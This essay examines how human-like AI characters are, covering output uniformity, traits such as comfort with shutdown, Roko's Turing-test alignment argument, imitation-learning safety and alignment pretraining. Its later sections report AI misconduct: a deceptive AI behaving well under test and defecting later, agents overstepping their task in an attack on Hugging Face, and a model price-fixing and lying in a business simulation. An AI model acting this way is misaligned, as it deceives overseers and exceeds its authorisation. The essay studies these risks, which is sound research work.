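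Different companies' models may be growing more alike in their answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The average distance between answers from different companies' models, measured as 1 minus their similarity, fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For 100 open-ended requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues treated each list of uses as a single text, so newer models may look more alike partly because they format their lists in the same way.

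Assistants' lack of variety doesn't seem to come from the human text they were trained on. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) had models continue Reddit conversations and found that models with only pre-training captured much more of human speakers' variety than assistants did. That fits the view that post-training favours one character out of many. The paper also describes a way to keep most of the variety by letting an assistant choose among continuations written by a pre-trained model.

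A model that gives the same answer every time may be giving the most common answer rather than an average one. Suppose 40 per cent of people would compare time to a river and the other 60 per cent would each think of something different. A model that always gave the most likely answer would produce "river" every time, even though most people would choose something else.

An AI that was average in every respect would also be unlike nearly everyone. Suppose 40 per cent of people are at the middle level of each of the 30 facets, and the facets are independent. The share of people at the middle level of all 30 is then 0.4³⁰, or about one in a trillion. Among the 117 billion people who have ever lived, the expected number is 0.13, so probably no one has had this profile. An AI that had it would combine common traits in a new way.

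Repetition in one model is also weak evidence that the model isn't like a person. If you asked one person for a metaphor in 50 separate weeks, they might well repeat a favourite. The overlap in favourites between models from different companies is better evidence, because 15 different people would probably not agree so often.

### Traits that no person has needed

Copying or averaging people's traits could not give an AI a trait that nobody has. Marks and colleagues mention several traits that might suit an AI and that rarely appear in fiction, including comfort with shutdown, the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself, and comfort with having no lasting memory. People rarely or never face the situations these traits involve, so it is hard to tell whether the traits are new or are existing human traits applied to new situations.

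An AI's comfort with being shut down would closely resemble attitudes people already have. Most people go to sleep without fear, many go calmly into general anaesthesia, and some face death with composure. An AI that could expect someone to switch it on again would be in a position more like that of a patient under anaesthesia than that of a dying person. But its calm might have a different source, because people who stay calm about death usually have some fear to overcome, and an AI might never have had any.

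The AI's other reactions can help show whether its calm is the familiar kind. People who can accept death calmly will often take insults and lost luggage calmly too. If an AI accepted shutdown without protest but became frantic over a failed program, calling it "calm" would be misleading, because it would have a narrower disposition that people have never needed a word for.

Being comfortable without lasting memory is a trait, but the lack of memory itself is a circumstance, and some people have lived with it. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet people who worked with him over the following decades found him consistently courteous. He still remembered his childhood, though, and a language model has no childhood to remember. An AI that was content to start each conversation afresh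 might have the acceptance that some patients learn, or it might not regard anything as missing.

Coordination between copies of an AI is the best candidate for a new trait. Twins, choirs and armies coordinate, but none of their members can be sure that another will reason in exactly the same way. Suppose two players must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Against a stranger, a player scores more by refusing, whatever the stranger does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Against an exact copy that is sure to make the same choice, both players get either 3 points or 1, which seems to favour cooperating.

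Philosophers disagree about that last step. Some reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so refusing is still better. An AI with copies would face the problem in practice. If it routinely treated its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do, it would have a habit that few people have had occasion to develop.

Copies of a language model don't always make the same choice, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. But the similarity of their answers helps them coordinate. Of the replies in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment that offered only one metaphor for time, 85.1 per cent used a river. Two such replies picked at random would therefore both use a river about 72 per cent of the time, even though they might come from different companies' models. Models asked to name the same metaphor without communicating would do well, and would need no special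 trait to do so.

It is also hard to prove that nobody has ever had a given trait. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and a person could be disposed to get along well with a thousand copies of herself without ever meeting one. It is more practical to ask whether familiar traits predict what an AI does in these unfamiliar situations. If the models that cooperate best with strangers also cooperate best with their copies, ordinary cooperativeness may explain both. If the two are unrelated, researchers would have a reason to treat coordination with copies as a separate trait.

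A trait that no living person has had could still come from people. Writers have imagined ghosts, gods and hive minds with their own dispositions, and a model learns from those stories too. Marks and colleagues suggest adding new stories to the training text, about AIs with the unusual traits they list. An AI that learned from such stories to be comfortable with shutdown would have a trait that people invented but perhaps never had themselves.

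### New ideas from familiar traits

An AI made entirely of recombined traits could still have ideas that nobody has had. Traits affect what people attempt and how long they persist, but don't determine what they discover. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz were very different men, but both invented calculus.

Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Artiles and colleagues on an "alien space of science", the research ideas that make sense but that existing groups of scientists are unlikely to propose. A scientist who heard one of these ideas could understand and test it. Proposing one may take a different education or an unusual combination of interests, but it doesn't take a new kind of character.

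The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a model compares time to a pickpocket. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, some nineteenth-century geometers found consistent new geometries by dropping the long-held assumption that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it.

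A machine might solve problems that people had missed just by combining known techniques, without inventing a new one or having an unusual temperament. A field with 1,000 known techniques has about 166 million possible sets of three. A mathematician who tried ten sets a day for fifty years would get through about 0.1 per cent of them. Most sets would be useless, but a machine might be able to try many more.

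Recent mathematics gives some evidence that AI can make discoveries of this sort. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects, the CM abelian varieties.

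Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check is strong evidence that the conclusion follows, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a modest share of the results are both correct and new, the model has found things that no person had. Mathematicians would have to study the proofs to decide whether any are transformational in Boden's sense or all of them combine and extend known methods.

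The wrong familiar traits could still hold an AI back. Changing the rules of a field often takes stubbornness, and an assistant that avoids disagreement might give up a good idea as soon as someone objects. But plenty of people are stubborn, so developers could look for that trait among existing characters.

Uniformity could be a more serious limit. If each of fifty approaches to a problem independently has a 2 per cent chance of working, trying them all gives about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will work. Trying the same approach fifty times still gives only a 2 per cent chance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of a request reliably increased the variety of models' replies. This may or may not hold for proofs, which, unlike metaphors, have to be correct as well as new.

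## What human likeness implies for alignment

Some people find the idea of human-like AI reassuring, because everyone has long experience of living with human minds. The writer Roko goes much further in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, which argues that AIs able to pass a demanding enough Turing test would give us a way to build a provably aligned superintelligence.

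Roko uses the strong-form Turing test, which an AI passes only if no test could tell it from the particular person it copies. The tester, which he calls a detector, may combine people and computers but can use no more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. It compares many runs of the person with many runs of the copy, each lasting about a year and starting from an ordinary state such as sleepy, energetic or slightly drunk. He assumes that every person could have a copy that no such detector can tell from the original.

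He thinks denying this would be rather mystical. In his view the brain is a computer, so it computes some function, and other hardware could compute the same one. Brains are noisy, but he argues they must correct most of the noise, because otherwise nobody could think coherently for long.

### Replacing people one at a time

Suppose an AI copy replaces the President of the United States while everyone else stays in place. If this made wars or recessions more or less likely, anyone could identify the copy by watching what happened to the world, and the copy would have failed the test. By assumption it can't fail, so every outcome must be as likely as before. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until copies have replaced everyone with any formal or informal power.

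Nobody would have to lose their job. The copies could receive information about the world, and robotic police and soldiers, for example, could carry out their decisions.

Roko counts an AI as aligned if it produces the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as continued human government would. He also offers a more ambitious definition, based on the team of up to ten billion people who would do best by any chosen standard for how well the world goes. The team may include people who have never lived but could have. Replacing its members one at a time gives an AI that scores as well as they would. Roko thinks such an AI would be vastly superhuman, though perhaps not the most powerful one possible.

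Each step of the argument works if the copies are perfect. Roko's definition doesn't quite guarantee perfect copies, because it limits the detector to 10³⁰ operations. On a common rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion people do about 2.5 × 10³² in a year. That is 250 times the limit, so the rest of humanity is too large to count as a detector. Raising the limit to 10³⁵ would solve this but make the assumption stronger, and one reader of the essay already put the chance of an AI passing at 10³⁰ below 1 per cent.

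### How small the differences would have to be

Real copies would be slightly wrong, and the errors could add up. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of some outcome, such as a major war, after *k* replacements. If each replacement changes this probability by at most *e*, then after *n* replacements

|*p*ₙ − *p*₀| ≤ |*p*₁ − *p*₀| + |*p*₂ − *p*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁| ≤ *n* × *e*.

Suppose we want to replace eight billion people and change the probability of war by no more than one percentage point. To guarantee that, *e* must be at most 0.01 divided by 8 × 10⁹, or about 10⁻¹².

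Turing tests don't measure win rates this precisely. After 250 games, the margin of error on a win rate is about 6 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so getting it down to 10⁻¹² would take nearly 10²⁴ games. Playing that many would take about a billion years, even if everyone alive played five-minute games without a break. Replacing only a thousand powerful officials would be far easier, but *e* would still have to be 0.00001, and measuring a win rate that precisely takes about ten billion games.

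The sum is a worst case, because random, independent errors would mostly cancel out, and an *e* of about 10⁻⁷ might then be enough even for eight billion people. But copies made by the same method would probably err in the same direction. AI "digital twins" of different people, for example, leaned towards the model's usual answers. If every copied politician were very slightly more agreeable than the original, no friend would notice, but a parliament of copies might pass a bad law that the originals would have narrowly rejected.

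Another reader raised a similar worry, comparing the copies to grains of sand added to a pile that seems stable until it collapses. Roko replied that the copies would behave like a thousand piles from the same well-mixed batch, which differ slightly but fall within the same range. This is a good answer if the copies are exact, but a small bias shared by all of them would make them like piles from a slightly different batch.

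Roko also says that nobody needs to run these enormous tests. He assumes only that accurate copies could exist, and developers might build and check them in a more practical way, such as testing how each copy deals with its immediate surroundings instead of simulating the whole world. Developers would still need another way to show that the copies are accurate enough, and current imitations of individuals often don't convince those individuals' friends.

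### Whether good conduct under test would last

Most of the essay's critics worried more about deliberate deception than about small errors. A clever AI might work out that it was being tested and behave like the person it was supposed to copy until it could safely do something else. Roko replied that such an AI would have failed the strong-form test, because the person would not have behaved that way.

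One critic answered with an analogy to a bank that tests job applicants for trustworthiness. Someone passes, gets the job, steals everything within reach and flees. It would be a mistake to say the thief failed the test, because a test comes before the point where it matters. If the bank had advertised both at a community college and on a private forum for con artists who are brilliant actors, the test would be almost useless, and the bank would do better not to attract con artists in the first place.

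If every applicant passes, the proportion of thieves is the same among those hired as among the applicants, and the bank can lower it only by changing who applies. For AI, this means developers have to rely on what they know about the training method. The critic was particularly worried about methods powerful enough to produce a superintelligence, because a Turing test could not distinguish a system that developers had limited to human ability from one that was hiding greater ability.

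Roko insisted that his strong-form test is a mathematical criterion, not a procedure anyone carries out. Like a building's centre of mass, it exists whether or not anyone can measure it. His critic then asked what use it was, since a criterion that covers all future conduct seems only to define an aligned AI as one that turns out to be aligned. Roko denied this, because the criterion compares AIs with people, whose behaviour we know from history. A person might also kill you if given the chance, and a copy has to do so with exactly the same probability.

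Roko's criterion is meaningful, but it can't serve as a test, because nobody can observe all of an AI's future conduct before deciding whether to use it. His argument supports the claim that aligned AI is possible if perfect copies are possible. The essay's title suggests that an AI that has passed a test is aligned, but the argument doesn't show this.

His better reply to the worry about deception is that the smallest model that mimics a person should leave out exotic behaviour, and that machine learning works because it favours small models over arbitrary ones that also fit the data. A deceiver would be larger, because it needs everything required to imitate the person, plus a goal of its own and a way to tell when it is safe to act on that goal. However, developers adjust an enormous network until it performs well, rather than searching for the smallest possible model. Training does not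 directly penalise a hidden goal that has never affected the network's output.

### Copies of people with power

Even perfect copies of people would inherit human faults. One reader listed ways human institutions already go wrong: dictators cling to power, officials take bribes, and governments build pyramids or commit genocide. Another suggested scanning one good person and making the copy a "virtual king". Roko doubted that the person had to be good. The reader replied that a lone king would have to be, but that if many copies governed, the system would need to be good instead, with something like a virtual constitution.

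His main answer is that the outcome would be at least as good as it would have been without AI, and he knows of no other proposal with that property. This is a lower standard than alignment usually implies. By his first definition, a world run by copies of cruel rulers counts as aligned if the originals would have been just as cruel. A third reader would accept something in between, an AI with the values of a sexist but basically decent uncle.

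Copying human government also wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI of another kind. Roko accepts this and wants every developer to avoid extremely powerful systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. He admits that critics may think this is too great a sacrifice and impossible to enforce, but says that having a known safe design to enforce would be serious progress. Another difficulty is that, by his own definition, exact copies of our present governments would be just as likely as the originals to fail to prevent a catastrophe.

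In reply to a critic, Roko argued more modestly that if someone can build a machine that makes human imitators, the technical part of alignment becomes mostly trivial. That would leave ordinary politics and the need to stop people from building anything more dangerous. He asked which of these three problems was the hard one. The reply was that all three were hard and that failing at any of them would be catastrophic, but Roko considered building the imitators by far the easiest.

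### Imitation as a safety method

An AI trained to do what a person would do might be safer than other AIs, even if it copies people imperfectly. It has less reason to look for methods that no decent person would consider, which an AI trained only to get results may find.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that developers already used imitation widely. Translation systems copied human translators, and object-recognition systems copied people who had labelled pictures. He did not expect such methods to become dangerous as systems grew more capable, but he thought they might stop working, leading developers to replace or supplement them.

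Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a similar view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments, including the argument from deception, that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

Training an AI to imitate people may not make it safe, because imitating a person's decisions may require planning. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a good imitator of human decisions should end up with something close to the process that produces them, which includes planning. For example, looking several moves ahead helps in predicting a strong chess player's moves. An imitator that learned to plan well but got the person's goals slightly wrong could pursue the wrong goals very effectively. This matters less if its plans would often lead to conduct that the training had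 already corrected.

Imitation can also go wrong when the system lacks the skill to do what the person does. Christiano warns in *Against mimicry* that the result then depends on how the system approximates a target it can't reach. A clumsy robot that copied a chef's rapid chopping as closely as it could might cut off someone's finger, while chopping more slowly would be much safer but less like the chef. Developers could instead tell the robot to maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. Christiano calls this fallback sensible, but he was interested in imitation partly to avoid the problems of maximisation.

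Some training methods resemble a repeated Turing test. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes one with three characters, Hugh the human expert, Arthur the learner and Eva the judge. In each round, Eva finds a rule that distinguishes Hugh's behaviour from everything Arthur has tried so far, and Arthur looks for behaviour that her rule would classify as Hugh's. This should make Arthur a better imitator. But because he was trained to satisfy Eva, his success with her would show very little, as with any machine tuned to pass a test, and someone else would have to test him.

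### When one mistake leads to another

An imitator's mistakes can also compound, because each action changes the situation the imitator faces next. If a system trained to imitate good drivers drifts slightly off the road, it will have seen few examples of how to recover, because good drivers rarely drift off the road.

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε each time it acts in a situation the person it imitates would have reached, and a task takes *T* actions. It has up to *T* chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake could lead to up to *T* wrong actions. The expected number of wrong actions can therefore be as high as *T*²ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this limit is one wrong action for a task of 100 actions and 100 for a task of 1,000. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, report that a better training method by Ross and Bagnell lowers the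 limit to *T*ε if the imitator can mostly recover from its mistakes, which would be 0.1 wrong actions for the longer task.

Earlier mathematical work assumed that the imitator could practise the same task repeatedly from a fresh start. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for situations that never restart. Their imitator begins with a large collection of possible models of the person and tracks how well each fits the person's actions. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

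For example, suppose two models of an office manager remain plausible. One gives a 70 per cent chance that she will answer a certain email and a 30 per cent chance that she will ignore it. The other gives each a 50 per cent chance. The imitator has a 50 per cent chance of answering the email, a 30 per cent chance of ignoring it and a 20 per cent chance of asking her. If one of the models is right, the imitator acting alone can't be more likely than she is to take either action. As it learns, the plausible models agree more often, so it asks less.

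Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. The imitator chose restaurants for them, deciding, for instance, whether a client should get a Michelin star or unfamiliar local dishes. A client would leave once the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4 per cent of the time, and no client left.

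Their main theorem guarantees that if a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, a similar disaster is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Roko's argument depends on this kind of guarantee for imperfect copies, but the theorem's upper limit on the probability is very loose. With the travel agency's settings, it is useful only for events whose probability under the person is less than 1 divided by a number with more than 10¹⁶ digits. The clients' loyalty is encouraging, but the limit is too loose to explain it.

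The theorem also requires that one of the imitator's models match the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model will always differ somewhat from the real person. They suggest that an imitator might still be safe if its best available model rarely led to disaster.

### Getting more out of an imitator

A faithful imitator of a person is no more capable than that person. A good copy of a competent engineer would be very useful, but it wouldn't design a machine that the engineer could never have designed. Developers who want more capability have to combine many copies or run them faster.

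In the discussion of Roko's essay, one reader describes such a plan. Developers would simulate the best alignment researchers, let them think for what feels to them like a very long time, and then launch a superintelligence with whatever design they recommended. A team running 100 times faster than people would do nearly two years of thinking in a week.

Nobody knows how people would behave during decades of thought in a sealed simulation with copies of themselves. Roko's definition doesn't cover this case, because it compares the copy with the person over an ordinary year. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, one reader worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The methods for making imitators more powerful also create such circumstances.

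Companies also have commercial reasons to go beyond imitation. A company that has built a good imitator of an engineer will soon want something better than an engineer, and its competitors may already be training systems to get results by any method that works. Current language models are only partly imitators. Pre-training teaches them to predict what people write, but much of post-training rewards them for succeeding at tasks. The case for imitation therefore applies more directly to pre-training than to the finished assistants.

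### Familiar dangers

According to the persona selection model, however, some benefits of imitation survive post-training. If an assistant is a character assembled from what a network has learned about people, its faults should be familiar human ones. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment.

Knowing how human-like an AI is would help researchers decide what to look for in it. They can use the many examples of deceptive people in human writing to find out how a network represents deception, then monitor the finished assistant for the same pattern. Anthropic already does this for selected traits when it examines a model before release.

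Developers can also use the theory to choose training examples, because every example they reward is evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say "I don't know" when asked about them, or to say that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the lie would make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

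Resentment could arise in a similar way. If the network portrays the assistant as someone forced to do menial work, it may also portray the assistant as wanting revenge. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the assistant as if its interests mattered morally, whether or not they do. Training it to deny having feelings might make things worse, because the network could come to portray the assistant as having feelings and lying about them.

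Familiar dangers can still be serious. A dictator's ambition and paranoia are easy to understand, but understanding them has often not been enough to stop him. An ambitious AI could also make many copies of itself and work without rest, so it might do more harm than an equally ambitious person.

### Good examples in the training text

If an assistant takes its character from stories about AI, training it on stories about well-behaved AIs should make it behave better. Many science fiction stories depict murderous computers, and alignment researchers have added detailed descriptions of AIs that deceive their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by training small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text.

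The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two choices. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or can make it loyal to the AI's own values and deceive anyone who checks. For about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers also had other language models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Either set made up about 1 per cent of a model's training text.

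This table gives the percentage of questions on which each model made the bad choice before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI may not have learned what is at stake. The model also improved on questions that had no matching documents, which shows that it hadn't just memorised particular answers.

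The good examples still made a difference after identical post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained with good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Adding a tenth as much of this text, only at the very end of pre-training, worked nearly as well. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

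The bad examples fit the theory less well, so the experiment shows much more clearly that good stories help than that bad ones do harm. The bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

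It is also unclear what a good score on these questions means for a powerful AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, and they chose between two written options rather than taking actions. Such questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose. A small model has little capacity to plan a deception, so its answers are reasonably good evidence of the character it has learned. A much more capable model could give the same answers to hide a different character, as the bank's con artists did.

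Good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely. Later training could still worsen whatever character pre-training had given the models.

### Goals outside the character

All of this assumes that the character drives the assistant's actions. If the network had goals of its own, like a shoggoth behind a mask, a search for human vices might find nothing, and better stories would improve the character without changing those goals.

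An AI system could have a goal that none of its characters has, and this doesn't require a hidden malicious agent. For example, a system that switched between characters to keep users talking could keep lonely people up late into the night, even if every character was kind and honest.

Marks and colleagues raise the subtler possibility that the network simulates a whole story as well as the assistant in it. In some stories, a decent person gradually becomes corrupt, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. In such a story, the assistant might start a long task with no bad intentions and no plan to acquire any, so examining its character at that point would reveal nothing wrong. Because this danger would come from human writing, researchers could study it there.

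Developers can't yet tell how much of an assistant's conduct comes from outside its character. They could still use good examples and look for familiar vices, since both take little effort and would help if the theory is even roughly right. But finding no such vices wouldn't prove that the assistant is safe.

### What agents' misconduct suggests about motives

AI agents have now misbehaved outside experiments, and people ask whether they had human motives. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went well beyond their task, as an overzealous employee might, but they followed a rule against manipulating people.

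That pattern doesn't require ambition or resentment. An agent rewarded in training for completing tasks may try whatever seems likely to work, unless training has specifically discouraged it. If human vices were the cause, we would expect some misconduct that didn't help with the task, such as spite towards the people in charge.

A simulation that Marks and colleagues describe is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Greedy people do this, and the network's training data certainly includes accounts of them. But a program with no human traits would also do it if it had calculated that price-fixing and lying increase profit.

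Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation when it had apparently reached the real internet, which suggests another possible explanation for misconduct. The bank-teller objection concerns an AI that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. An AI that mistakes the real world for a test could cause harm because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. However, the model's claim may have been insincere, just as people who have done something wrong sometimes say they thought it didn't count when they don't believe that.

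Researchers could learn more by changing what the misconduct achieves. They could put an agent in an isolated copy of a company's network, where breaking a rule would help it finish its task sooner in some runs and bring no benefit in others. An agent that cared only about the task should not bother breaking the rule when there was no benefit. If the agent still broke it, and did so more often after a user had insulted it, resentment would be a much better explanation.
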